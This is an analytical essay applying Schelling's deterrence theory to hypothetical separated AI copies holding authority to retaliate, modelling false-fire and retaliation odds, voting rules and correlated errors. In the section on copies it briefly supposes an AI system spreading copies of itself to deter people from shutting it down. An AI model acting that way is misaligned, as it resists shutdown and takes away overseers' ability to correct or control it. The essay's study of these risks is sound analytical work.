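# Disagreement among AI copies as a threat that leaves something to chance

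## Deterrence, separated copies and the question they raise

Deterrence is the use of a threat to keep someone from doing something. Usually whoever makes the threat also decides whether to carry it out. In the case considered here, which is so far hypothetical, several running copies of one artificial intelligence (AI) system have the power to retaliate but have lost contact with each other and with whoever put them in place. The copies may disagree about whether an attack has happened, so an adversary who knows their situation faces a threat that nobody fully controls. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that such a threat can work where a firm one fails. His argument may apply to disagreeing copies, or the copies may mostly add to the danger of a war that nobody wanted.

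### Why a threat of mutual ruin is hard to believe

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats deterrence as persuading an enemy that holding back is in his own interest. The threat succeeds when the force behind it does not have to be used. For that, the adversary (the party the threat is meant to deter) has to believe both that he will be punished if he commits the violation (the act the threat is meant to prevent) and that he will be left alone if he does not. Schelling mentions the second condition only in passing, as an implicit promise of "nondestruction", but it matters a great deal when a threat can be carried out by mistake.

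The first condition is credibility. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) define a credible threat as one whose target believes that a violation will bring the promised punishment. They also give a weaker definition, which requires only that the target believe the risk of punishment is unacceptably high. Schelling's solution depends on the weaker definition.

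He set out to solve a problem that arises when carrying out a threat would ruin the threatener too. Nuclear powers protect themselves with a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survive an attack. If both sides can retaliate this way, neither can attack the other's homeland and expect to escape destruction. This discourages a direct nuclear attack but does much less to deter smaller violations, such as the invasion of an ally. Charles de Gaulle, as president of France, asked whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. The doubt is reasonable, because once the invasion has happened, the threat has failed. The threatener must then choose between doing nothing and starting a war that will destroy its own cities, and an adversary can work this out in advance.

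One remedy is for the threatener to give up the choice of whether to carry out the threat. Schelling argued that American troops in Cold War Europe served as a "trip wire" because an attack there would draw the United States into war whether or not it wished to fight. But if the adversary has misread the warning or can no longer stop his own forces, a threatener committed to certain war has to go through with the disaster or show that the threat was empty.

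### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling answers this in chapter 8 of the book. Ordinarily, he says, a threatener should say "I will" and never "I may", because "I may" admits that the choice is still open, and the adversary can guess what the threatener will choose. The exception is a threat whose fulfilment is partly outside the threatener's control, which takes the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The sources of doubt he suggests include accidents, the influence of third parties and faults in the decision-making process.

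His leading example is inadvertent war, more often called accidental war, which neither side's leadership decides to start. Suppose every Soviet move against a neighbour puts American forces on higher alert, and a false alarm or an officer's panic is more likely to start a war when forces are on alert. The Soviet leaders then have a reason to hold back even if they feel sure no American president would choose to go to war over the move. If they go ahead and nothing happens, that is little evidence that the move was safe.

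Schelling's picture of the brink of war rests on the same idea. He asks the reader to imagine a curved slope that gets steeper toward the chasm, where anyone standing may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the adversary roped to him. A cliff edge would be the wrong picture, because a person can stand firmly there and decide whether to jump.

In the alert example, the danger deters because it rises when the Soviet side presses forward and falls when it relents. A risk of accident that stayed the same whatever the adversary did would give him no reason to hold back. He also has to know about the danger, or at least suspect it.

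Schelling found some of this chance within governments. He writes that even a calm, orderly government's decisions depend on who is in the room and which studies happen to be finished. An official acting on delegated authority "cannot necessarily reproduce the decision" that a president or cabinet would have reached. This is the chapter's closest parallel to AI copies, since a copy with authority to retaliate is also a delegate, and an owner who installs ten copies has ten delegates.

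### Copies, and why an owner might arm them

A trained AI system is a large file of numbers called weights. Any suitable computer that holds the file can run the system, and many computers can run it at once. Here, a copy is one of these running instances, with the same weights and initial instructions as the others. The owner is the state, organisation or AI system on whose behalf the copies hold the power to retaliate. An AI system could be an owner if, for instance, it spread copies of itself to deter people from shutting it down. Retaliation could be nuclear or take another form, such as a cyberattack.

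The reason to arm several copies is the same as the reason to disperse missiles. If retaliation depends on one leader in one building, an attacker who destroys the building may escape punishment. Governments dealt with this during the Cold War by delegating launch authority. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances, and they describe the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a live communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

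Copies at many sites would carry this logic further, since there would be no single bunker to destroy and perhaps no official involved. They might also make the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer, unless programmed otherwise, does not take into account that using nuclear weapons would be ruinous, so a leader who hands it the decision has tied his own hands. Their argument is about automation in general and does not require more than one machine.

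Copies can lose contact in several ways. The attack that calls for retaliation may also destroy cables and relay stations, an adversary may jam the signals, the owner may keep its sites silent to hide them, or the equipment may break. Copies that can reach neither each other nor their owner are called separated copies, and each must judge alone. A separated copy may be unable to tell whether it lost contact because a capital was destroyed or because a power supply failed.

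Identical copies of an AI may reach different verdicts for at least three reasons. The resulting differences are called copy divergence. First, the copies may have different evidence, because one site is close to an explosion and another is far away. Second, they may have different histories. A copy that keeps records of past events will interpret new events in light of them, and a copy that keeps learning will no longer have quite the same weights it started with. Third, language models commonly pick each successive piece of text by a weighted random draw, so a single copy can answer the same question differently on two occasions. How much copies diverge in practice is an empirical question, and they may also make the same mistakes.

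### Ten copies and a broken link

Suppose a state installs ten copies at ten hidden sites. Each controls enough weapons to retaliate without help. All ten have instructions to retaliate if an enemy has attacked the owner. This condition is the trigger. One night the link to the owner fails at every site, and the sites cannot reach one another.

A seismometer at site 2 has registered a shock that could be a large explosion or an earthquake. Site 5 has recorded only the loss of contact, but the copy there has a log of three earlier outages, all caused by maintenance. Site 9 has clear signs that someone deliberately jammed the link, and no sign of anything worse.

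The copies at sites 2 and 5 may disagree about what has happened, and better sensors would help them. The copy at site 9 may know exactly what happened and still have to decide whether deliberate jamming counts as an attack. Better sensors can't answer that question if the owner didn't settle it when writing the instruction.

As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Dead Hand required an explosion as well as a dead link, and a person had to take the final step. The ten copies have neither safeguard. They also cannot vote, so a single copy can decide to retaliate whatever the other nine conclude.

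Two probabilities therefore matter to everyone involved:

- The retaliation chance, R, is the probability that at least one copy retaliates after a violation.
- The false-fire chance, F, is the probability that at least one copy retaliates although there was no violation.

An owner wants the adversary to believe that R is high. It also wants F to be low, both because a false fire could start a war and because an adversary who expects the copies to strike him anyway loses little by committing the violation. For the copies, Schelling's two conditions come down to the gap between R and F. A wide gap gives the adversary a reason to hold back, but that reason disappears if the gap closes, even if R is close to certainty.

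### What nuclear-armed states have promised

No nuclear-armed state has announced that it gives launch decisions to AI, and most have said they will not. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements in favour of human control from the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea, the other two states that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons.

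The seven statements vary in strength. In May 2026 the United States said that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases when informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Russia reported that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it has opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. China joined the United States in November 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. India repeated its position at the United Nations in October 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes its delegate as saying that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

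A more recent understanding between Washington and Beijing is broader but less formal. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision in which "SI" plays a part, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The agreement would cover conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained it. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.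 The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference.

These are declarations of policy, and outsiders have no agreed way to check them. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, says of the 2024 statement with China, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by Daryl Kimball, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, since states have agreed on no definitions, rules or means of accountability. The statements are decent evidence of what governments intend in peacetime, but weaker evidence of what a government would do if it feared that an enemy could kill its whole leadership in one blow.

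They also leave room for AI in the steps before a launch decision. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control who took part in the same ChinaTalk conversation, wants AI used throughout early warning and detection, while the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Kimball worries that leaders under stress will trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. If an official in each of the ten bunkers relied on a copy to interpret the dead link, the promise of human control would technically be kept, but disagreement among the copies might still determine which officials fire.

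### Three views of the disagreement

Schelling's reasoning suggests that disagreement strengthens deterrence, because an adversary who faces ten copies that decide separately cannot count on all ten to hold back. A second view is that disagreement mainly makes accidental war more likely, because one mistaken copy is enough to start a war and the adversary may be unable to prevent the mistake by behaving well. A third view is that the owner cannot use the risk at all, because the owner cannot measure it, show it to the adversary, or reduce it once the adversary gives way.

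Almost nothing has been written directly on this question. *Out of the Loop* comes closest. It applies Schelling's ideas to automated launch and tests them in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the British public. But it studies whether automation makes a threat more believable, and does not consider several machines that began alike and then reached different verdicts. Schelling was writing about officials and the equipment of 1960. The case for each view therefore has to draw on his work, later deterrence theory and evidence about how AI systems behave. Applying the arguments about human delegates to AI copies is an extension that none of these sources makes.

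## When a threat that may go off by accident is worth making

A threat that can go off by accident could do harm even when the adversary obeys it. In chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling built a simple model of how much of this risk a threatener can accept. The model depends on an assumption about when the accident happens, and that assumption fits separated AI copies badly.

### How much retaliation the adversary has to expect

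Schelling's model has two players, here the adversary and the owner. The adversary chooses first. If he holds back, he gets 0 and the owner gets 1. If he commits the violation and nobody retaliates, he gets 1 and the owner gets 0. If he commits it and the copies retaliate, he gets −X and the owner gets −Y. These numbers measure how strongly each side feels about an outcome. If X is 99, the adversary considers retaliation 99 times as bad as getting away with the violation is good.

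With no threat in place the adversary takes his gain, because the owner prefers 0 to −Y and he knows it. Now suppose the owner can arrange in advance that a violation will bring retaliation with probability R. If the adversary goes ahead, he can expect (1 − R) − R·X, which is the same as 1 − R(1 + X). Holding back gives him 0. He has no reason to go ahead if R is at least 1/(1 + X). This is Schelling's floor, and with X at 99 it comes to 1%. (The 99 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured it.)

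A one per cent risk can be enough for a threat to work. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it will run to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of winning and falls as the feared outcome gets worse. Schelling's floor is in effect a formula for the adversary's resolve, and it may be quite low when the feared outcome is nuclear war.

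Schelling says that threatening more than 1%, to be safe, would do harm only if something could go wrong, since nobody carries out a threat that works. But a threat may fail, for instance because the owner has misjudged what the adversary wants. If the probability of failure is P, the owner can expect (1 − P) − P·R·Y, which is above zero only if R is below (1 − P)/(P·Y). If Y is 99 and P is 10%, R has to stay below about 9%. Threatening certain retaliation would then be far worse than making no threat, while threatening a 2% chance of retaliation would be well worth it.

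### What accidents add

*We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), describes two risks of making a threat. The adversary may defy it, or he may comply and the threatened action may happen by mistake anyway. Schelling gives two examples of such a mistake. A watchdog kept to bite trespassers may also bite people who do not trespass. In the other example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe the threat until the car is going dangerously fast, and by then they may crash before the hitchhiker has had time to understand and obey.

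For cases like these Schelling assumes that the chance of an accident is a fixed fraction, a, of the chance that the threatener will carry out the threat after a violation. A fiercer dog bites more burglars and also more passers-by. For the copies this means F = aR. When the adversary obeys, the owner gets 1 if there is no false fire and −Y if there is one, so it can expect 1 − F(1 + Y). Making the threat is worthwhile only if F(1 + Y) is below 1, or in terms of R:

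R < 1/(a(1 + Y))

When Y is 99, the owner can accept a false-fire chance only below a ceiling of 1%, counted over the whole time the copies stay armed. If a is 0.2, the false-fire chance is a fifth of the retaliation chance R, so R must stay below 5%. Schelling advises choosing an R barely above the floor, because a higher one adds danger without making the other side more likely to obey.

Holding the fraction fixed is a simplification. An owner who tells its copies to treat more kinds of event as an attack will probably raise both R and F, but not necessarily in proportion, and a may also change with the number of copies.

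Dixit and colleagues apply the same pair of limits to President Kennedy's naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962. The risk of war had to be high enough to make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw his missiles, and low enough for Kennedy to tolerate. In their account, neither leader could keep the risk within those limits. A Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended. The US Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, although the defence secretary had told it to go more gently. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began, and according to other accounts he later put it between one in three and even.

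Under Schelling's ceiling, that 20% risk would have been justified only if Kennedy thought war was less than four times as bad as removing the missiles was good, assuming the whole risk fell on a Soviet Union that was ready to comply. The comparison is rough, because his figure was a guess about war by any route. He also feared that Khrushchev would use the missiles to force the West out of Berlin, so doing nothing was dangerous too. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could judge nuclear war to be only four times as bad as removing the missiles was good.

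### When the danger does not end with compliance

Schelling leaves the floor unchanged when he adds accidents to the model. This is right for the hitchhiker, because danger he has already survived gives him no reason to choose either way. By the time he decides whether to throw the gun away, the car has either crashed or not, and if he obeys, the driver slows down.

The watchdog is a harder case because it may also bite someone who decides not to climb the fence. If it is nearly as likely to bite passers-by as climbers, a burglar adds little to his risk by climbing.

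Separated copies are more like the dog than the driver. An adversary who decides against the violation cannot tell the copies, and his decision does not repair the link. In the earlier example, the copy at site 9 can still conclude that the jamming was an attack. So the adversary has to compare the danger if he goes ahead, R, with the danger if he holds back, F, over the same period, such as one night's blackout.

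Schelling does not work out this case. What follows extends his model to it. Going ahead still gives the adversary 1 − R(1 + X), but holding back now gives him −F·X where it used to give him 0. He has reason to hold back only if

R(1 + X) − F·X ≥ 1

The owner still needs F(1 + Y) to be below 1. If F is again a fixed fraction of R, the floor rises from 1/(1 + X) to 1/(1 + X − aX). Some value of R will then satisfy both sides only if

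a < (1 + X)/(1 + X + Y)

The table gives the results when X and Y are both 99.

| a (F as a fraction of R) | Schelling's floor for R | Floor if the danger continues | Ceiling for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 1.25% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 1.66% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.98% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 2.46% | 1.67% |

When a is 0.2, a fairly wide range of values works for the owner. At 0.5 the range is very narrow, and at 0.6 no value works, because deterring the adversary takes at least 2.46% and the threat is worth making only below 1.67%. An owner who relied on Schelling's original floor of 1% would think that values between 1% and 1.67% worked, arm its copies accordingly, and run a real risk of war without deterring the adversary.

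The limit of about one half assumes that both sides dread war equally. If the owner dreads it ten times as much, so that Y is 999 while X stays at 99, then a must be below about 0.09. In other words, a false fire must be less than about one eleventh as likely as retaliation.

The owner also has to guess X. Suppose that a is 0.2 and Y is 99, but that the adversary wants his prize more than the owner supposed and regards retaliation as only 19 times as bad as success would be good. The floor is then about 6.2%, which is above the ceiling of 5%, so no threat of this kind is worth making against him. Such a misjudgement would not be unusual. Powell argues that contests of nerve between nuclear powers occur only when the two sides are unsure which of them is more resolute, because if they knew, the less resolute one would give way at the start.

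### Only the added risk deters

The extended condition can also take this form:

(R − F)/(1 − F) ≥ 1/(1 + X)

The right-hand side is Schelling's floor. The left-hand side is the risk that the violation adds among the cases in which the adversary would have been safe if he had held back. When F is small, this is very nearly R − F. The floor therefore still holds, but it applies to the added risk rather than to R. With X at 99, an R of 1.2% and an F of 0.1% are enough.

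Economists who study courts have a close relative of this result. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, consider a person who can gain g by a crime and would pay f if convicted. Courts convict some innocent people and acquit some guilty ones. A person who cares only about the average result will obey the law if f, multiplied by the difference between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's, is greater than g. The two chances correspond to R and F. (The formula is slightly simpler than the one for the copies because the convicted thief keeps his gain.)

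Rizzolli and Stanca then ran two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another under different risks of the innocent being punished and the guilty going free. Both errors weakened deterrence, and punishing the innocent weakened it more. Once the experimenters held the expected benefit of stealing constant, the two errors had the same effect, which suggests that participants were weighing risks rather than reacting to injustice itself. The experiments give some reason to think that people notice the danger of obeying as well as that of disobeying, but petty theft in a laboratory is poor evidence of how large the effect would be for a government facing nuclear war.

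Work on retaliation doesn't always count that danger. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a group of states that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. He defines R and F much as they are defined here. The adversary attacks if R is below B/(B + C), where B is the benefit of an attack that goes unanswered and C is the cost of retaliation. This threshold is Schelling's floor in different notation, and it does not include F. Aambø uses R − F separately, to rank voting rules by how well they distinguish real attacks from false alarms.

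The owner has to look at F alone as well as at the gap. For a group of four in which two votes are enough to retaliate, he averages over 13 invented sets of error rates and gets an R of about 92% and an F of about 12%. He concludes that an adversary would attack only if the benefit were about 11.5 times the cost. If the adversary also faces the 12% chance of retaliation when it holds back, the extended condition lowers that figure to about 10, so deterrence is only slightly weaker. But with Y at 99, the owner could not accept a false-fire chance of even 1%, and this group's is about 12%.

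### Which accidents depend on the adversary

Some false alarms don't weaken deterrence. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, argues that economists had treated two kinds of mistake as one. A speed camera may give a false reading for a driver who is obeying the limit, which makes obeying less worthwhile. Or the police may misread a number plate and fine him for somebody else's speeding. That can happen whether or not he speeds, so it doesn't affect his incentive to obey.

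A copy makes the number-plate mistake if it blames the adversary for an attack by a third country or mistakes an earthquake for an explosion. In the extended model, an independent risk of this kind doesn't affect the adversary's choice, because it raises R and F together and the risk that his violation adds still has to reach the same 1/(1 + X). The owner bears all of the danger and gets no deterrence from it. If an owner raised R from 2% to 5% by installing copies that panic at earthquakes, the adversary would be no more inclined to hold back.

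A copy's mistakes about what the adversary is doing can weaken the threat or strengthen it. Suppose a copy may mistake his military exercise for the start of an attack. If he has to hold the exercise, he is in danger even while he complies, so he has less reason to comply. But if he can cancel it, he may avoid even actions the owner permits. Lando reports earlier work which similarly found that drivers who can choose any speed may go slower than the law requires, in case their speed is misread. This only holds if the errors are modest. When readings have little to do with actual speed, slowing down does little to protect the driver, who might as well go faster. Likewise, an adversary might have little reason to hold back if the copies were so erratic, or so unlike one another, that he couldn't tell which of his actions would set one off.

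Accidents may also depend on the adversary more than they do in the watchdog example. If they become more likely in a crisis, as in Schelling's alert example, whoever starts the crisis brings some of the risk on himself. For separated copies, the adversary's influence over the risk depends largely on why the link fails. If it fails mainly because he jams it or attacks the relay stations, most false fires will follow actions he could have avoided, but if the main cause is broken power supplies, most will happen when he has done nothing.

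But a risk that rises in a crisis has to fall again when the adversary backs down, or the threat stops deterring him partway through. Suppose that F is 0.1% on an ordinary night and 3% during a blackout, and that R is 3.5% if the adversary goes on from the blackout to the violation. X is again 99, so the added risk has to reach 1 percentage point to deter him. On an ordinary night, the whole plan would add about 3.4 points, so he leaves the link alone. Once the blackout has begun, going on to the violation adds only about half a point, which is too little to stop him. The driver in Schelling's story can lower the risk at that moment by taking his foot off the accelerator, but the owner cannot reach its copies to calm them. If a power supply failure caused the blackout, the adversary is in the same position even though he did nothing to cause it.

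## How disagreement among many copies changes the odds

The last two conditions assume that the owner can set R and F. With separated copies, R and F depend on how ready each copy is to retaliate, how many copies there are, and how often they disagree. A simple model shows that disagreement can raise both R and F even if no copy becomes more aggressive. The probabilities for copies below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones, and the arithmetic applies published formulas to a case their authors did not consider.

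### From one copy to a thousand

Suppose that during a single blackout a copy retaliates with probability p if the adversary has committed the violation and with probability q if he has not. If p is 5% and q is 0.1%, the copy would leave 19 out of 20 violations unpunished, and it would fire at an innocent adversary in one out of a thousand blackouts.

Now let there be n copies, any of which can act alone. Assume also that they judge independently, so that one copy's mistake makes another's no more likely. After a violation each copy holds back with probability 1 − p, so all n hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other case at least one of them retaliates, which gives

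R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and, by the same reasoning for a blackout without a violation,

F = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Copies | R | F | F as a fraction of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% | 0.025 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 63% | 0.63 |

As the number of copies grows, R rises quickly and then levels off near its maximum, while F keeps climbing. Increasing the number from 100 to 1,000 adds about half a percentage point to R and more than 50 points to F. The gap between them is widest at about 78 copies and narrows after that. Schelling's assumption that F is a fixed fraction of R is therefore a tolerable approximation for ten copies but a poor one for a thousand.

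A thousand copies seems plausible. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems are easy to duplicate and that developers can spread the cost of training one over millions of instances. A thousand missile sites would be very expensive, but a thousand computers able to launch a cyberattack might not be.

R rises because the copies disagree, not just because there are many of them. Ten copies that always reached the same verdict would act like one copy, with an R of 5% and an F of 0.1%. Out of 20 violations, 19 would bring no response and one would bring retaliation from all ten. If the copies judge independently, about eight violations out of 20 bring some retaliation, usually from one copy. The average number of copies that retaliate after a violation is one half in both cases.

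### The copy readiest to fire

When any copy can act alone, the copy most willing to fire decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the same problem among people. Each of several people can take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for the group, but each has to estimate the value of the step and may get it wrong. If the step is harmful, the probability that at least one person takes it has the same formula as F.

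"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which an action's true value is one unit below zero and people's estimates of it have errors with a standard deviation of one unit. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about half, even if nobody is reckless, selfish or biased. The paper's historical cases include Thomas Austin, who imported European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

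Bostrom and colleagues contrast the unilateralist's curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a group's collective judgement gets more reliable as the group grows, if its members are right more often than not and err independently. But the highest individual estimate tends to get further above the truth as the group grows. Whether any separated copy acts depends on that highest estimate rather than on a combined judgement like a jury's.

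The mechanism behind the curse is also useful to an owner after a real violation, because the tenth copy can still retaliate if the other nine wrongly conclude that nothing has happened. It therefore raises R as well as F.

A response that a language model rarely gives can become likely to appear at least once over many attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next piece of text, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Those 10,000 samples resemble 10,000 copies considering the same evidence, although answering a harmful request is very different from launching a weapon.

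Some copies may be more likely to fire than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula in which every query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Suppose nine copies have a q of 0.1%, but the tenth has spent years logging hostile manoeuvres near its site and now has a q of 2%. F is then about 2.9%, and the tenth copy accounts for most of it. If all ten copies had a q of 0.1%, F would be 1.0%.

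### Moderate and catastrophic punishment

Whether a higher R is worth a higher F depends on how bad retaliation would be for each side. As before, the added risk, (R − F)/(1 − F), has to reach 1/(1 + X) to deter the adversary. The owner's expected loss from accidents, F(1 + Y), also has to stay below 1, the value of being obeyed.

For independent copies, the added risk simplifies to 1 − ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ, which grows with every copy. Adding copies therefore never entirely removes the adversary's reason to hold back, though it can leave him with little to gain from doing so. With a thousand copies, he would suffer retaliation in 63% of blackouts even if he held back. The upper limit on the number of copies comes from the owner's side.

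In the first case, both sides dread retaliation as much as nuclear war, and X and Y are both 99. The added risk has to reach 1%, and a single copy adds 4.9%, so more copies increase the danger without benefiting the owner. The expected loss from accidents is 0.1 with one copy. With ten, it rises to about 1.0, almost as much as the owner hoped to gain, and an eleventh copy would make the threat worse for the owner than making no threat.

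Suppose instead that X and Y are both 4, perhaps because the retaliation is a cyberattack that closes ports for a few weeks. The added risk then has to reach 20%. One copy adds too little risk, and so do ten copies that always agree. Ten copies that judge independently add about 40%, which makes the threat worth making, and the expected loss from accidents is about 0.05. Five independent copies would also be enough.

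| X and Y | Copies needed to deter | Most copies the owner can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 223 |
| 19 | 2 | 51 |
| 99 | 1 | 10 |
| 999 | 1 | none |

Schelling's upper limit on R is about 9% when Y is 99 and the threat has a 10% chance of failing. This limit allows even fewer copies. Only one is possible, because one copy gives an R of 5% and two give almost 10%. When Y is 4, the same chance of failure sets no upper limit on R.

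Schelling used chance to make an oversized threat smaller. Disagreement among copies that can each act alone instead makes a small risk of retaliation larger. This helps an owner whose threat is too weak but harms one whose threat is already frightening enough.

### When copies make the same mistake

Independent judgement is a strong assumption for systems with identical weights. Suppose that 80% of the time all ten copies make the same judgement, as if one copy had judged for all of them, and that they judge independently the rest of the time. R is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 12%, and F is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1.0%, or about 0.28%. The correlation between two copies' verdicts is then 0.8. This is plausible, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.9 between the errors of two answers from the same model.

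Shared judgement makes ten copies behave more like one. This helps the owner when X and Y are 99, because the expected loss from accidents falls from 1.0 to 0.28 and an R of 12% is still more than enough to deter the adversary. When X and Y are 4, however, ten copies no longer deter, and the owner would need 35, compared with five if the copies judged independently. The owner also couldn't keep adding copies to be safe, because R can never exceed 24% in this arrangement while F keeps rising. Beyond 282 copies, the adversary again has no reason to hold back.

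Researchers who combine answers from language models often convert a number of correlated answers into a smaller number of independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two members. By that formula, ten copies with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2. But the formula describes how much a vote count varies, whereas the danger here is that even one copy fires. It takes nearly three independent copies to produce an F of 0.28%, so an owner who relied on the figure of 1.2 would underestimate the danger by more than half.

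The assumption that copies either agree completely or judge independently is also crude. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a smoother model of shared error, in which each AI system errs when the sum of two factors, one common to all the systems and one private to it, passes a threshold. If ten copies lean toward retaliation in this way, with the same p and q and with the common factor supplying 80% of the variation, R is about 15% and F is about 0.5%.

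R is more than 60% lower than with ten independent copies, while F is only about 50% lower. F falls less because a false fire requires a more extreme misreading than a justified retaliation does, and under this model the copies are less likely to share extreme misreadings. Shared error of this kind would reduce the owner's deterrence by a larger proportion than it reduced the danger.

### Voting, and the link it needs

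A voting rule can reduce false fires much more sharply. If at least two of ten independent copies must favour retaliation before any weapon fires, R is about 8.6% and F is about 0.0045%. The vote cuts R to roughly a fifth and F to less than a two-hundredth, because two copies rarely make the same mistake on the same night. With X and Y at 99, this is a far better threat than ten copies without a vote. With X and Y at 4, the owner would need 17 copies, but F would be only about 0.013%, compared with 0.5% for the five copies needed without a vote.

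Voting gives little protection against mistakes that the copies share. If all ten make the same judgement 80% of the time, the two-vote rule leaves F at about 0.08%, compared with 0.1% for a single copy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar weakness in a panel of nine language models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

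The United States requires votes from two separate crews to launch its land-based Minuteman III nuclear missiles, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, a US Air Force article. This rule stops one crew from launching alone and lets several crews overrule one that tries to block an authorised launch. According to the National Park Service's *ewo countdown*, which describes a launch at the Delta One control centre, the second vote came from another launch centre or an airborne command centre.

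Separated copies cannot send that second vote. If the rule still applies when the link fails, R drops to zero and an adversary can disable the deterrent by jamming the link. If the rule lapses, each copy can again act alone just when its evidence is likely to be worst.

People may also remove safeguards in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan said he had found evidence that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base rigged their Minuteman missiles in 1962 so that they could launch them without authorisation from Washington (Connor, *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*).

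One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest, among others that need no communication, is for each agent to demand stronger evidence than it would alone, as a careful bidder at an auction bids less when there are many rivals. Suppose the owner makes each of ten copies cautious enough to cut q to 0.01%. If the copies' evidence follows a bell curve, p falls to about 1.1%. Together, the ten copies have the same F as one ordinary copy, 0.1%, but roughly twice its R, at about 11%. So independent copies can improve the threat without adding to the danger.

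This remedy depends on how many copies are still running, which a separated copy cannot find out. If the attack destroyed seven of the ten, the three cautious survivors would have a combined R of about 3.4%, less than that of one ordinary copy.

The other remedies fit separated copies less well. The owner could let one chosen copy decide for all, but that would give the adversary a single site to destroy. Or each copy could retaliate only if it expected most of the others to vote for retaliation. Copies might predict one another well, since they share the same weights. But a copy that assumed the others had seen the same evidence would expect them to agree with it, so the rule would not restrain it.

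### Where the model is too simple

The formula for R counts every copy the owner installed, but a violation may include an attack on the copies themselves. If the attack destroys seven of ten ordinary copies, R falls from 40% to 14%. F stays at 1.0%, because all ten copies are running when no violation has occurred. With X and Y at 4, the three remaining copies would not be enough to deter a violation.

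The risk of a false fire also grows with each blackout. If the link fails five times while the copies are armed, the chance of at least one false fire rises from 1.0% to about 4.9%, assuming the blackouts are independent. R stays the same because it is the chance of retaliation after one particular violation. For an owner with Y at 99, whose ceiling for F is 1%, even three copies would be too many.

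The model also holds p and q fixed as the number of copies changes. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that adding guards at nuclear facilities can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Sagan proposed three mechanisms: several guards share an error, guards leave the work to one another, or people overcompensate by taking more risks because they have extra protection. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three in *How a System Backfires*, and the results supported two. An owner with a hundred copies might similarly overcompensate by testing each one less carefully, which could raise q.

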